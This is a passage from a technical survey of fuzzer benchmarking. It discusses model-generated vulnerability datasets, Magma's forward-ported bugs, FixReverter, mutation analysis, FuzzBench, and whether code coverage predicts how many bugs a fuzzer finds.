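| One attempt, no extra help | 68.2% | 0% |
| With taint analysis | 75.5% | 2.8% |
| With repeated attempts | 77.6% | 3.5% |
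| Full method | 77.6% | 7.5% |

A model working in one pass could usually make a plausible change that broke nothing, but it never produced a demonstrated vulnerability. This is a reason to be careful with collections of model-written bugs that nobody has run.

Lbath and colleagues call their vulnerabilities near-realistic. They compared the functions changed by their edits with those changed by real security patches and found a statistical distance of 0.165, where 0 means identical distributions. The distance between two collections of real patches was 0.190. This shows that the edits are about as local as real ones, but it is weak evidence of how hard the bugs are to find. Training on the collection also helped models repair real vulnerabilities. The best result was for the open model Gemma 4 31B, whose success rate on one test rose from 58.0 to 72.7 percent. This suggests the bugs have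 something in common with real ones, although the model also learned from a stronger model's working methods.

A set like this could be used to compare fuzzers without LAVA's dependence on constants, but it would probably still be too easy. Candidates were most often rejected because the proof of vulnerability never triggered them, and some of those may have been real bugs that were hard to reach. The first method, which produced 643 of the 1,034 vulnerabilities, favours places near existing harnesses and supplies triggering inputs that the fuzzer libFuzzer found. A comparison based on those vulnerabilities would leave out bugs that libFuzzer couldn't find, which are the most useful for telling whether a new fuzzer is better.

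## Real bugs restored to current software: Magma and later designs

Magma tries to provide bugs that are easy to count, as LAVA's are, but that also resemble the mistakes programmers make. Organic bugs in old software have that realism but are hard to count. Hazimeh and colleagues took 118 bugs that developers had already fixed in seven widely used open-source programs and put them back into the latest versions. The programs are the image libraries libpng and libtiff, the XML parser libxml2, the PDF library Poppler, the encryption library OpenSSL, the database SQLite and the programming language PHP.

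Magma puts known bugs back into the latest release of each program, where developers should have fixed all the other known bugs. Testing fuzzers on old releases would be simpler because they still have their bugs, but any one release contains few known bugs. Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, which uses old releases, averages about two bugs per program (47 in 24 programs), while Magma averages 17. An old release may also contain bugs that the researchers have overlooked, so they can't tell what caused some of the crashes.

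### How Magma restores a bug

Hazimeh and colleagues call their method forward-porting. It has three steps:

1. Find the change that fixed the bug and undo it. This can be awkward, because one change may fix several bugs and one bug may need several changes.
2. Work out from the fix exactly when the program would go wrong, and write this as a condition that is either true or false.
3. Insert a probe (they call it a canary) just before the faulty code. Whenever the program gets there, the probe records that the input has reached the bug, and if the condition is true, that the input has triggered it.

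A separate program reads the probes' counts every few seconds, so researchers don't need to sort crashes to learn when each bug was first reached and triggered.

The second step is the hardest to get right. Hazimeh and colleagues illustrate it with a program that calculates `c / (a * b)`, which fails if it divides by zero. Their probe checks whether a or b equals zero. But the variables hold only 32 bits, so if a and b are both 65,536, their product is too large to fit and wraps round to zero. The program would then divide by zero without triggering the probe. This example is not one of the 118 bugs, but it shows how easily a condition can miss a case.

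Magma's team ported every bug by hand. About a third of the fixes affected more than one block of code, function or module, which makes porting hard to automate. HexHive, the Swiss research group that maintains Magma, reports that two undergraduates with no security experience added over 60 bugs in one semester, spending less than 1.8 hours on each.

### Problems with the probes

Each time a Magma probe runs, it adds the result of its comparison (1 or 0) to the count, using the same kind of arithmetic as LAVA's guard. This avoids an ordinary if-statement, where an input that triggered the bug would execute a new branch that a coverage-guided fuzzer would detect. A fuzzer that splits comparisons into small steps could even work its way towards the condition, as on LAVA-M.

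Compound conditions needed more work because they usually create a hidden branch. To check whether a or b is zero, a program normally looks at b only if a isn't zero. Hazimeh and colleagues wrote short pieces of assembly code that always check both. A fuzzer that tracks how data moves through memory could still detect the probes, so the researchers suggest repeating an experiment without them to see whether the results change.

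Another problem is that a program's behaviour after its first fault may be meaningless. Suppose a function stores a string's length in the memory right after a 16-byte buffer, copies the string into the buffer, and then divides by the stored length. A string of 16 or more characters overflows the buffer, and an empty string causes a division by zero. C marks the end of a string with a zero byte, so a 16-character string takes up 17 bytes. The last byte overwrites the stored length and changes it from 16 to 0. The function then divides by zero, and the probe for the division bug would report a bug that this input should not trigger.

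Magma ignores all probes after the first triggered bug in a run. The disadvantage is that a bug never counts if every input that triggers it triggers another bug first.

The third problem is that a restored bug may be impossible to trigger. Developers may have added another check elsewhere in the program since they fixed it, and only a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the bug, can rule this out. When the paper appeared, 54 of the 118 bugs had such an input, and Hazimeh and colleagues call these bugs verified. A few of the inputs came from bug reports, and fuzzers generated the others. If a fuzzer misses one of the other 64 bugs, the fuzzer may be poor or the bug may be impossible to trigger.

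### Reached, triggered and detected

An input reaches a bug if the program runs the faulty code, and triggers it if the condition for the fault is also true. The fuzzer detects the bug if it notices that something went wrong. Each of these can happen without the next, as four of Magma's bugs show:

| Bug | Average time to reach | Shortest average time to trigger | Fuzzers that never triggered it in 24 hours |
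|---|---|---|---|
| AAH003 (libpng) | 8 seconds | 10 seconds | 0 of 7 |
| AAH007 (libpng) | 11 seconds | 57 seconds | 5 of 7 |
| AAH001 (libpng) | 12 seconds | 14.6 hours | 3 of 7 |
| MAE115 (OpenSSL) | 12 seconds | 10.1 hours | 1 of 7 |

AAH001 and MAE115 are easy to reach but hard to trigger. In AAH001, libpng calculates a number from an image's properties and then divides by it. For an ordinary colour image, the number is one more than three times the width. It is stored in 32 bits, so it wraps round to zero at 2³², which happens when the width is exactly 1,431,655,765 pixels. This value does not appear in the program, so a dictionary of the program's constants, which worked so well on LAVA-M, would not help.

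To trigger AAH007, a fuzzer only has to produce a valid image with a section named eXIf. Honggfuzz did this in about a minute, probably because it replaces the string comparison function with one that reports partial matches. SymCC-AFL needed 23 minutes, and the other five fuzzers failed.

AAH003, a bug in the libpng library, is easy to trigger but hard to detect. Libpng has two ways to look up the size of an image's colour table, and they can return different sizes. This mismatch is not a memory error, so AddressSanitizer doesn't report it, and a fuzzer can trigger the bug thousands of times without detecting it.

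To separate triggering a bug from detecting it, Magma can stop the program as soon as any condition is true, which simulates a perfect sanitizer. Researchers can then replay the saved inputs with a real sanitizer to see which bugs it detects. Some triggered bugs would do no harm, because Magma takes its conditions from developers' fixes, and HexHive explains that these fixes often forbid more than is needed to prevent a crash.

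### Seven fuzzers on Magma

Hazimeh and colleagues tested AFL, AFLFast, AFL++, FairFuzz, MOpt, Honggfuzz and SymCC-AFL. They ran each fuzzer ten times for 24 hours and ten times for seven days on every target, which took 200,000 hours of processor time. All fuzzers started from the same seeds.

In the 24-hour trials, the fuzzers together reached 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43, and no single fuzzer triggered more than 37. The paper describes the 43 as 79 percent of the 54 verified bugs, but this figure is nearly circular, because most of those bugs count as verified only because a fuzzer had triggered them. The 43 are 36 percent of all 118 bugs, but that figure may understate how well the fuzzers did, since some of the bugs may be impossible to trigger.

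The fuzzers reached 31 bugs without triggering them, and reached 15 of these within 30 seconds on average. Under a measure based on code coverage, a fuzzer would get full credit for the code containing those 15 bugs almost immediately.

Most differences between AFL, AFLFast, AFL++ and SymCC-AFL were not significant under the Mann-Whitney test, although ten trials may be too few to distinguish such similar tools. Honggfuzz and MOpt were significantly better than all the others on three of the seven programs. FairFuzz was significantly worse on libxml2, OpenSSL and PHP, even though its developers had reported that it achieved the highest coverage on a libxml2 tool.

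Some of these results probably reflect the set-up more than the fuzzers' search methods. Honggfuzz ran at least three times as many inputs per second as the fuzzers based on AFL. SymCC-AFL never reached five PHP bugs that every other fuzzer reached within 15 seconds, which suggests that it didn't work properly on PHP. Every fuzzer also triggered one libtiff bug faster through a harness written for fuzzing than through an ordinary command-line tool.

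The seven-day trials changed the ranking. The fuzzers triggered seven bugs that none had triggered in 24 hours. MOpt triggered all seven and Honggfuzz only one, so MOpt did best overall.

Hazimeh and colleagues also list 17 simple bugs that all fuzzers found consistently within 24 hours, except that SymCC-AFL missed the three in PHP. Another 75 bugs were never triggered in that time. Only the remaining 26 could show much difference between the fuzzers.

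### Trials that never find the bug

Fuzzers often find a bug in some trials but not in others, which makes the average time to find it misleading. Suppose a fuzzer finds a bug in four of ten 24-hour trials, after 2, 5, 9 and 20 hours. The mean of these times is 9 hours, which makes the bug seem fairly easy to find, even though the fuzzer didn't find it in the other six trials. A fuzzer that finds the bug after 10 hours in all ten trials would have a slightly worse mean, although it is clearly better.

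Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use survival analysis, and Hazimeh and colleagues apply it to bugs. A bug "survives" until the fuzzer finds it. The Kaplan-Meier estimator multiplies together the shares of trials that get past each discovery:

| Hours | Trials still looking | Share that continue without finding the bug | Estimated survival |
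|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 9 | 8 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 20 | 7 | 6/7 | 60% |

When every trial runs for the full time, this estimate is the share of trials that haven't found the bug yet. The method is more useful when a trial ends early. If one of the six unsuccessful trials had broken down after 7 hours, only seven trials would still have been searching for the bug at 9 hours, and six at 20. The estimate at 24 hours would then be 9/10 × 8/9 × 6/7 × 5/6, or 57 percent. The method counts the broken trial only for the hours it ran, instead of treating it as a full-length failure.

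The whole curve is informative, but people usually want a single number. One way to get one is to count each unsuccessful trial as 24 hours, which gives a mean of 18 hours. Magma's published averages appear to be calculated this way, since a bug that a fuzzer never triggered has an average of exactly 24 hours. The mean depends on the time limit. If the six unsuccessful trials had continued for seven days without success, it would be 104 hours.

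Another option is to assume that the fuzzer is equally likely to find the bug in every hour. The ten trials ran for a total of 180 hours before finding the bug or ending without it, and four of them found it, so the expected time is 180 / 4, or 45 hours. HexHive fits this kind of model, an exponential distribution, in its sample report. The assumption of a constant chance is doubtful, because a fuzzer may get permanently stuck or may first need to discover a new part of the program.

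Ten trials can still mislead, whichever statistic is used. In the 24-hour trials, SymCC-AFL triggered the bug AAH001 fastest, averaging 14.6 hours to Honggfuzz's 17.7. Hazimeh and colleagues suggest that SymCC-AFL's ability to solve equations explains this. In the seven-day trials, Honggfuzz averaged 12.2 hours and SymCC-AFL 76.8. A longer limit can't lower this kind of average for the same trials, so Honggfuzz was presumably luckier in the seven-day trials.

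### Reversing the pattern of a fix

Adding bugs by hand is slow, so Zhang, Patterson and colleagues (2022), in *FixReverter*, automated something similar. They studied the fixes for 814 published vulnerabilities and based three patterns on 170 of them:

- **Conditional abort** (155 fixes): the developer added a check that leaves the function or loop if a value is bad.
- **Conditional execute** (9 fixes): the developer added a further condition for running a block of code.
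- **Conditional assign** (16 fixes): the developer added a line that corrects a bad value, for instance by reducing a length to the maximum allowed.

Ten of the fixes served as examples of two patterns. The FixReverter tool looks for code that matches either pattern and removes the check. Most of these checks were probably precautions that the programmer took from the start, rather than fixes. The resulting bugs are therefore realistic in form, but unlike Magma's, they are not known to have existed in the program.

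Removing an unnecessary check does not create a bug, so the tool analyses whether the harness can reach each check and whether the checked value later affects a memory access. This ruled out 71 percent of about 28,000 candidates. Zhang and colleagues then discarded 102 more that crashed on the seed inputs. The remaining 7,910 bugs, spread over ten programs, make up a set called RevBugBench. The conditional-abort pattern accounts for 85 percent of them.

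A crash can have more than one cause. Zhang and colleagues rerun the crashing input with only one triggered bug present at a time, then with combinations of two or three. If removing a single check is enough to cause the crash, they count it as an individual cause. Sometimes a crash requires two missing checks, because one lets data be corrupted and the other lets the program use that data.

They ran five fuzzers three times each for 24 hours. Together the fuzzers reached 1,927 of the bugs, triggered 638 and found 219 individual causes, plus 221 combinations. AFL++ found the most individual causes with 146, followed by Eclipser with 139, AFL with 120, libFuzzer with 115 and FairFuzz with 108. These figures are sums of the medians for each program. Three trials are too few to show that AFL++ is better than Eclipser, but the bugs distinguish between fuzzers to some extent. All five fuzzers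 found 91 of the 219 causes, and another 42 were each found by only one fuzzer.

### Mutation analysis

*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2023) used an established way of judging software tests rather than imitating past bugs. Mutation analysis involves making many small changes to a program, called mutations, and measuring how many of them the tests detect. The paper used 31 kinds of change, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than or equal to", adding 16 to a size limit or deleting a function call. Applying these wherever possible in seven test programs produced 141,278 mutations.

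A fuzzer "kills" a mutation if it finds an input on which the changed program ends differently from the original, normally by crashing. Fuzzing each changed program separately would take far too long, so Görz and colleagues saved time in two ways:

1. They first ran each fuzzer on the unchanged program for 48 hours and tried the resulting inputs on the mutations. This quickly killed the easy ones.
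2. They combined the surviving mutations into groups that were unlikely to interfere with each other, and fuzzed each group for one hour. If a group crashed, they worked out which mutation was responsible.

It still took about four years of processor time to test each fuzzer. These are the shares of all mutations:

| Fuzzer | Reached | Killed | Killed with AddressSanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 30.9% | 8.8% | 9.1% |
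| Honggfuzz | 30.4% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| AFL | 24.6% | 8.4% | 8.5% |
| libFuzzer | 25.9% | 7.5% | 7.9% |

The four fuzzers killed mostly the same mutations. AFL++ killed 95 percent of the mutations that at least one fuzzer killed. AFL's figures are less reliable because AFL crashed on most mutations of one program and its coverage varied widely on another.

Across the four fuzzers, 97.5 percent of kills came from inputs generated on the unchanged program. Görz and colleagues conclude that current fuzzers hardly ever target a particular fault and mostly find faults by happening to run the right code.

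Görz and colleagues examined 100 mutations that had survived 24 hours of fuzzing. Eleven did not change the program's behaviour, 84 changed it but were unlikely to crash the program, and only five might have caused a crash. A fuzzer that relies on crashes would therefore miss most of these mutations, however good its inputs, so the low kill rates do not mean that fuzzers miss more than 90 percent of dangerous bugs. They argue that researchers should put more effort into detecting wrong behaviour, and their data support this.

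To test whether mutations resemble real vulnerabilities, researchers checked 100 recent CVEs and found that 71 of them could be reintroduced by a mutation. They included mutations that also break normal use, such as reversing a check so that the program accepts invalid data and rejects valid data. The result shows that the mutations include many realistic faults, but not that a typical mutation is realistic.

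The three designs trade the quality of each bug against the number of bugs:

| | Magma (2020) | RevBugBench | Mutation analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the bugs | Individual past bugs | Patterns in past fixes | General rules for small changes |
| Bugs or changes | 118 | 7,910 | 141,278 |
| Reached by any fuzzer | 74 (63%) | 1,927 (24%) | 44,816 (32%) |
| Found by any fuzzer | 43 (36%) | 219 (2.8%) | 13,053 (9.2%) |

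"Found" means that a bug was triggered in Magma, a crash with an individual cause in RevBugBench, and a kill in mutation analysis. The percentages can't be used to compare difficulty, because nobody knows how many of the changes in the last two columns could ever cause a crash. Automation gives researchers far more bugs, but again leaves them without a known total of findable bugs to measure against.

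### Objections to Magma

Magma is small, with 118 bugs, only seven of them in libpng. HexHive writes that reviewers mainly criticised the manual work that keeps it small. HexHive replies that automating forward-porting would take five to ten person-years of research, and that people would still have to check every bug. This argument is convincing for restoring particular past bugs, but FixReverter does something easier, and many of the bugs it adds may not be real.

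A second objection is that Magma favours bugs that fuzzers can find, because most of the inputs that verify its bugs come from fuzzers. Hazimeh and colleagues call this a non-issue, since anyone who triggers another bug can add the input to Magma. But a bug that no existing fuzzer can trigger will stay unverified unless someone works out an input by hand, and finding such bugs would most clearly show the value of a new kind of fuzzer.

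The opposite bias also exists. If developers used AFL while writing a program, they fixed the bugs it found before release, and those bugs never appeared in public reports. Görz and colleagues point out that a benchmark built from reported bugs then underrates AFL. Someone who switched to another fuzzer because it scored higher might start missing the bugs AFL had been catching.

The third objection is that developers can tune a fuzzer to a public list of bugs. Hazimeh and colleagues accept this risk. They considered generating new programs automatically, but thought the result would be unrealistic. Instead, they argued that Magma is easy to update, so its programs and bugs can change over time, though this only helps if someone updates them.

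### Upkeep and use

Magma grew to nine programs and 138 bugs with version 1.2 in 2021, then stayed the same for about four years. By then, 57 of the 138 bugs could no longer be inserted into the current versions of the programs, according to *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026).

A bug that can still be inserted into current software may no longer work. *In the Magma chamber* (Riom, Houy and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 32 of Magma's vulnerabilities and warned that if the faulty code becomes unreachable, the benchmark tests fuzzers on an impossible task. The thesis *Investigating the Effectiveness of Forward-Porting Bugs* describes an attempt to restore 22 vulnerabilities in three libraries. Only two of the vulnerabilities could be reached, and one triggered. Finding proof by hand that a bug still works is also slow. *Maintaining Magma*, Vaccino's poster on a summer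 project to check Magma's bugs, lists seven completed proofs and five in progress.

Version 1.3, from 2025, repaired most of the broken bugs and retired 11 of the 138, leaving 127. Hazimeh and colleagues also found 246 newly published vulnerabilities in the nine programs but apparently added none of them, so fuzzer developers have been able to study all the remaining bugs since 2021. In April 2026, the installation instructions in HexHive's *Getting started* still pointed to version 1.2.1.

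In a 24-hour test of Magma version 1.3, AFL++ triggered 40 bugs, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. Together, the three fuzzers reached 77 of the 127 bugs and triggered 43. AFL++ had not stood out in 2020, except on libtiff. It may have improved since then, but the bugs and settings also changed. Hazimeh and colleagues do not give the number of trials.

Researchers use Magma widely despite these problems. *The Impact of Magma* lists 45 papers from well-known conferences and journals that used it between 2021 and September 2025, including 14 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Twelve of the 45 are about directed fuzzing, where a known location and an explicit condition for each bug are especially useful.

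*Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) calls Magma the only widely used fuzzing benchmark with verifiable ground-truth bugs. The paper's experiment covers 21 bugs in OpenSSL and Poppler, with ten 12-hour trials for each fuzzer and program. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) uses Magma to check a method on known bugs, but describes some combinations of fuzzer and program as saturated, with no variation for its main measure to detect. But 84 of the 127 bugs remained untriggered in the test of Magma version 1.3. Nobody knows how many of those can still be triggered.

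## Code coverage measured at scale: FuzzBench

Magma depends on people to restore and check every bug, but researchers can measure code coverage on any program. In March 2020, Google launched a free service that tests fuzzers this way. According to the announcement, Google's *FuzzBench* (2020), academic papers often used too few programs, too few or too short trials, and no statistical tests, because a proper experiment can be prohibitively expensive. Running ten 24-hour trials of each of ten fuzzers on 20 programs would take 2,000 processors a full day.

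*FuzzBench* (Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues, 2021) puts the cost of a similar 20-trial experiment at over $2,000 on Google's cloud. Developers need to repeat such experiments many times while they improve a fuzzer. Setting up other people's fuzzers also takes a lot of work, and some researchers told the FuzzBench team that they had spent several months on an evaluation.

### How an experiment runs

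1. A researcher writes about 100 lines of code that tell FuzzBench how to build and run the new fuzzer, and submits them with a list of fuzzers and programs to compare. Researchers who want to keep their fuzzer secret until publication can ask for a private experiment.
2. FuzzBench builds every combination of fuzzer and program. It also builds an extra copy of each program for measuring coverage.
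3. It runs 20 trials of each combination for 23 hours. Every trial gets its own virtual machine with one processor core and 3.75 GB of memory.
4. Every 15 minutes, it saves the inputs that the fuzzer has kept. It then runs them on the extra copy of the program and records which code they execute.
5. It publishes a report with rankings, statistical tests and the raw data.

The trials last 23 hours instead of 24 because they use Google virtual machines that cost a fifth of the normal price but cannot run for longer than a day.

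The 22 standard programs and their harnesses come from OSS-Fuzz. They range in size from the compression library zlib, with 875 edges, to bloaty, a tool for analysing compiled programs, with about 90,000. Some have thousands of seeds and others have none, as with OSS-Fuzz projects in general.

FuzzBench measures coverage on an extra copy of each program because fuzzers measure it in different ways. AFL, for example, misses some edges when two of them share a slot in its record. Using one fuzzer's measure for all of them would favour that fuzzer, as happened in the FishFuzz evaluation. The extra copy uses a coverage tool from the Clang compiler that none of the fuzzers use.

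### Ranking fuzzers across programs

FuzzBench combines the results from all the programs in two ways. For the average rank, it ranks the fuzzers on each program by median coverage and averages each fuzzer's ranks. For the average score, it expresses each fuzzer's median coverage as a percentage of the best median on that program and averages each fuzzer's percentages.

Average rank and average score can produce different winners. Suppose fuzzer A covers 1,000 branches on each of two programs but 500 on a third, while fuzzer B covers 990, 990 and 1,000. A has the better average rank (1.33 against 1.67), but B has the better average score (99.3 against 83.3). Average rank doesn't reflect the size of a lead, while one very bad result can greatly lower an average score.

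In FuzzBench's *2024-05-22-bases report* (2024), AFL++ had the best average rank, but LibAFL had the best average score. The report is marked incomplete, so these figures may not be final. Metzman and colleagues say it is unclear which ranking method is better, and they publish both rankings.

FuzzBench compares fuzzers on a single program using the Mann-Whitney U test and A12. Across programs, it uses the Friedman test to check whether the fuzzers' ranks differ more than chance would explain, and then the Nemenyi test to find which pairs differ.

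In their main experiment, Metzman and colleagues compared 11 fuzzers on the 22 programs, using almost 13 years of processor time. AFL++ had the best average rank, 3.68, followed by Honggfuzz with 4.45, while Honggfuzz had the best average score. But the top seven fuzzers by average rank did not differ significantly from each other. Two average ranks had to be about 3.5 places apart to count as different, so even this large experiment could only distinguish the best fuzzers from the worst.

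They ran the whole experiment twice more. AFL++ had the best average rank all three times, while Honggfuzz came second, fourth and third. The overall order is therefore fairly stable, although Zhang and colleagues later found that rankings on individual programs often change.

The fuzzers also covered mostly the same code. Only 3,566 regions were covered by one fuzzer alone. Metzman and colleagues give this as 0.16 percent of all covered regions, but their total is more than four times the number of edges in the programs, so they probably counted each region once for every fuzzer that covered it. The true share may be closer to 2 percent.

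### What developers learned from it

By 2021, FuzzBench had run more than 150 experiments for outside users. Many of them compared two versions of the same fuzzer, which is simpler than finding the best of 11 fuzzers.

When libFuzzer did badly on the database SQLite, libFuzzer's developers noticed that it was producing much larger inputs than AFL did. They traced this to a bug in the code that combines two inputs, and fixed it. AFL++'s developers discovered that they had accidentally made their fuzzer worse when they added features from AFLFast. Honggfuzz's developer used FuzzBench to check which ideas from libFuzzer were worth copying.

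Entropic is a version of libFuzzer that uses a different method to choose which inputs to mutate. ClusterFuzz had been running both versions because each might find things the other missed. In FuzzBench's main experiment, Entropic covered 10,964 regions that libFuzzer missed, while libFuzzer covered only 446 that Entropic missed. There was therefore little reason to keep running the older version.

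OSS-Fuzz switched from AFL to AFL++ because of AFL++'s performance on FuzzBench. The difference between the two fuzzers' average ranks in the main experiment (3.68 and 4.82) was not statistically significant, though the switch may well have been the right decision.

FuzzBench also casts doubt on many published comparisons, because AFL's initial stage of systematic mutations can take days and a 24-hour trial may end before its random mutations begin. When Metzman and colleagues turned the stage off, AFL did significantly better. MOpt, which can skip the stage by itself, was significantly better than AFL with the stage but no better than AFL without it. Much of MOpt's apparent advantage may therefore have come from skipping a stage that AFL's users can also turn off.

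This may help explain why benchmarks disagree about MOpt. It was one of the two strongest fuzzers on Magma and also did well in *UNIFUZZ*, another large comparison, by Li, Ji and colleagues, but it ranked slightly below AFL in FuzzBench's main experiment. Metzman and colleagues also ran an experiment that counted bugs, and MOpt still had no large lead, so measuring coverage instead of bugs doesn't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. FuzzBench also ranked AFL++ much higher than Magma did, partly because Magma's developers hadn't used an AFL++ feature that helps it match constants.

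### No fuzzer wins everywhere

Li and colleagues found more than 15 serious flaws in fuzzers while preparing 35 of them for use on a common platform. They then tested eight fuzzers on 20 real programs. They measured how many bugs each fuzzer found, how severe or rare the bugs were, how quickly and consistently it found them, its code coverage, and the computing resources it used.

No fuzzer was best on every program. According to Metzman and colleagues' summary of the bug counts, MOpt beat AFL on 17 programs, but Honggfuzz and MOpt were each the best fuzzer on only three. The crash analysis tool and the method of adding coverage tracking to the programs also had large effects on the results. Anyone claiming that one fuzzer is better than another therefore needs to specify the programs and the measure.

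Metzman and colleagues tested how much the set-up matters by repeating their main experiment under different conditions. These are the average ranks of five of the 11 fuzzers, where lower is better:

| Fuzzer | Main experiment | Seven-day trials | No seeds | Seeds from OSS-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 3.68 | 3.93 | 3.70 | 4.10 |
| Honggfuzz | 4.45 | 5.05 | 3.23 | 5.98 |
| Entropic | 4.50 | 3.84 | 2.43 | 5.60 |
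| AFL | 4.82 | 5.34 | 7.30 | 4.78 |
| libFuzzer | 7.86 | 7.89 | 4.61 | 7.00 |

Extending the trials to a week changed little, but removing the seeds moved libFuzzer from far behind AFL to well ahead of it. Without seeds, AFL made little progress on six of the programs, probably because it couldn't get past comparisons with magic values. AFL++, libFuzzer, Entropic and Honggfuzz all detect such comparisons and extract the constants from them. AFL++ made no progress on libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, until its developers enabled this feature.

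The last column shows the results when the fuzzers started from inputs that OSS-Fuzz had collected over many years of processor time. On most programs, they performed almost identically. The worst fuzzer's average score was 97 percent, compared with 86 percent in the main experiment. This setup is the closest to how Google uses fuzzers, and the one in which their coverage differs least. It is also biased against AFL, AFL++, libFuzzer and Honggfuzz, because those fuzzers had generated the inputs and had already reached the code that was easy for them to reach.

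Removing the dictionaries hardly changed the rankings, although a dictionary had made a great difference on LAVA-M.

Wolff and colleagues measured such effects more generally in *Fuzzing* (2022) and found that the ranking depends substantially on the programs and seeds. AFL ranks higher and libFuzzer lower when the programs are larger or the seeds already cover more code. The effect of the seeds is consistent with the table above. A benchmark's designers can therefore unintentionally favour one fuzzer by choosing typical programs and good seeds.

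### The dispute over coverage

Coverage can be measured without known bugs, and it gives a result even when no fuzzer finds any bugs. It also provides much more data. Magma's original programs have between seven and 22 bugs each, while most of FuzzBench's have thousands of edges. Coverage is relevant to finding bugs because a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs. Metzman and colleagues also point out that most fuzzers leave bug detection to sanitizers, so a fuzzer's main job is to generate inputs that explore the program.

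Klees and colleagues and Magma's developers object that a fuzzer can run faulty code without finding the bug, and fuzzers on Magma did quickly reach some bugs that they never triggered. Coverage is necessary for finding bugs, as the opposing argument holds, but it doesn't follow that a fuzzer with 5 percent more coverage finds more of them.

In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2022), Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman directly tested the relationship between coverage and bug finding. Szekeres and Metzman had helped build FuzzBench, so they had some reason to hope that coverage would do well. The three researchers ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs from OSS-Fuzz, with 20 trials of 23 hours for each combination. They chose from program versions in which OSS-Fuzz had found relatively many bugs, so that there would be enough to count.

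Google had planned from the start to add crashes to FuzzBench's measures, and by this time the service could count bugs as well as measure coverage. It groups crashes much as ClusterFuzz does, and this grouping reduced the fuzzers' 341,595 crash reports to 409 apparent bugs. Two software engineers checked these by hand and found only 235 distinct bugs, so the automatic count was 74 percent too high. This is much smaller than the error from stack hashes on cxxfilt, but still large enough to affect a close comparison.

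Böhme and colleagues deliberately chose buggy versions of the 24 programs, but no fuzzer found any bug in seven of them. On the other 17, they found a very strong correlation between branch coverage and the number of bugs found, averaging 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. But when they ranked the ten fuzzers on each program by coverage and then by bugs, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.50.

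### How both results can be true

This invented example shows the total number of branches covered and bugs found by three fuzzers on one program:

| Fuzzer | After 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 23 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 branches, 1 bug | 4,600 branches, 3 bugs | 5,000 branches, 5 bugs |
| B | 3,900 branches, 2 bugs | 4,500 branches, 4 bugs | 4,900 branches, 7 bugs |
| C | 3,500 branches, 0 bugs | 4,100 branches, 2 bugs | 4,500 branches, 4 bugs |

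In each row, coverage and bugs are perfectly correlated, because the number of bugs rises whenever coverage does. But after 23 hours, the order is A, B, C by coverage and B, A, C by bugs. Böhme and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0.5 for these two orders. Someone who chose a fuzzer by coverage would pick A, which found two fewer bugs than B.

Böhme and colleagues calculated their correlation similarly, from average totals at successive times during the trials. Neither total can fall as a trial goes on, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed and is weak evidence that coverage can identify the better of two fuzzers. The agreement between rankings is more relevant to that question.

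Rankings can exaggerate tiny differences, so Böhme and colleagues also compared pairs of fuzzers whose results differed significantly in both coverage and bugs. The two measures picked different winners on about 11 percent of programs. This sounds like good agreement, but some of it would happen by chance. They corrected for this with Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of programs on which the measures agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If one fuzzer nearly always wins on both measures, *p*ₑ is high. For example, if the measures agree on 90 percent of programs but chance alone would produce 80 percent, *κ* is only 0.5. In this experiment, *κ* was 0.53, conventionally called weak agreement.

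When Böhme and colleagues counted only differences that were extremely significant in both coverage and bugs (p ≤ 0.0001), the two measures disagreed on just 4 percent of programs. But someone who measures only coverage can't tell which differences in bugs are significant. When they applied the threshold to coverage alone, disagreement rose to 18 percent, so a highly significant lead in coverage doesn't guarantee a lead in bugs.

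Longer trials did not bring coverage and bug finding into closer agreement, and running more than 20 trials helped very little. The number of programs mattered a lot. With five randomly chosen programs, the agreement ranged from negligible to very strong, so a small study could have supported either side of the dispute. Böhme and colleagues recommend using at least ten programs and reporting both coverage and bugs.

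### Are bug counts any better?

The 2022 experiment used the number of bugs as the standard and coverage as a substitute for it. But a ranking based on a few rare bugs can be mostly chance. Madadi and colleagues, including Böhme, tested this in 2026 using the 2022 data and a new experiment of similar size on Magma.

They randomly divided the test programs into two halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They repeated this for up to 10,000 divisions:

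| Measure on one half | Measure on the other half | Agreement on FuzzBench | Agreement on Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, a fuzzer's coverage on half of the programs predicted its ranking by bugs found on the other half better than its bug ranking on the first half did. On Magma, coverage and bug ranking were about equally good predictors. Bug rankings were probably more consistent on Magma because its developers had deliberately put many bugs into each program.

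Madadi and colleagues compare coverage to the time a student spends studying and bugs to an exam score. The score on an exam with few questions depends heavily on which topics come up, so study time may predict the next score better than the last score does.

This is a strong reason not to dismiss coverage because of the 2022 results, since much of the disagreement that Böhme and colleagues found may have come from noise in the bug counts. Coverage can still be consistently wrong about some fuzzers. For example, a fuzzer designed to trigger bugs in code that others have already reached might find more bugs without covering more code. These experiments could not show whether coverage would undervalue such a fuzzer, because nearly all the fuzzers tested used coverage to guide their search.

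Coverage also becomes less useful during long runs. Zhang and colleagues note that it eventually plateaus, and differences between fuzzers then become hard to measure. In the 2022 experiment, the fuzzers reached most of their final coverage within the first 15 minutes. Bugs found later came with small increases in coverage, and Böhme and colleagues point out that a fuzzer may still find new bugs when it can't reach any new code.

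### Errors in the coverage measurements

Using an independent tool removes one bias but does not make the measurements exact. *The Things That Count* (Holl, Weiß and Borgolte, 2026) found possible errors at every stage of FuzzBench's measurement process.

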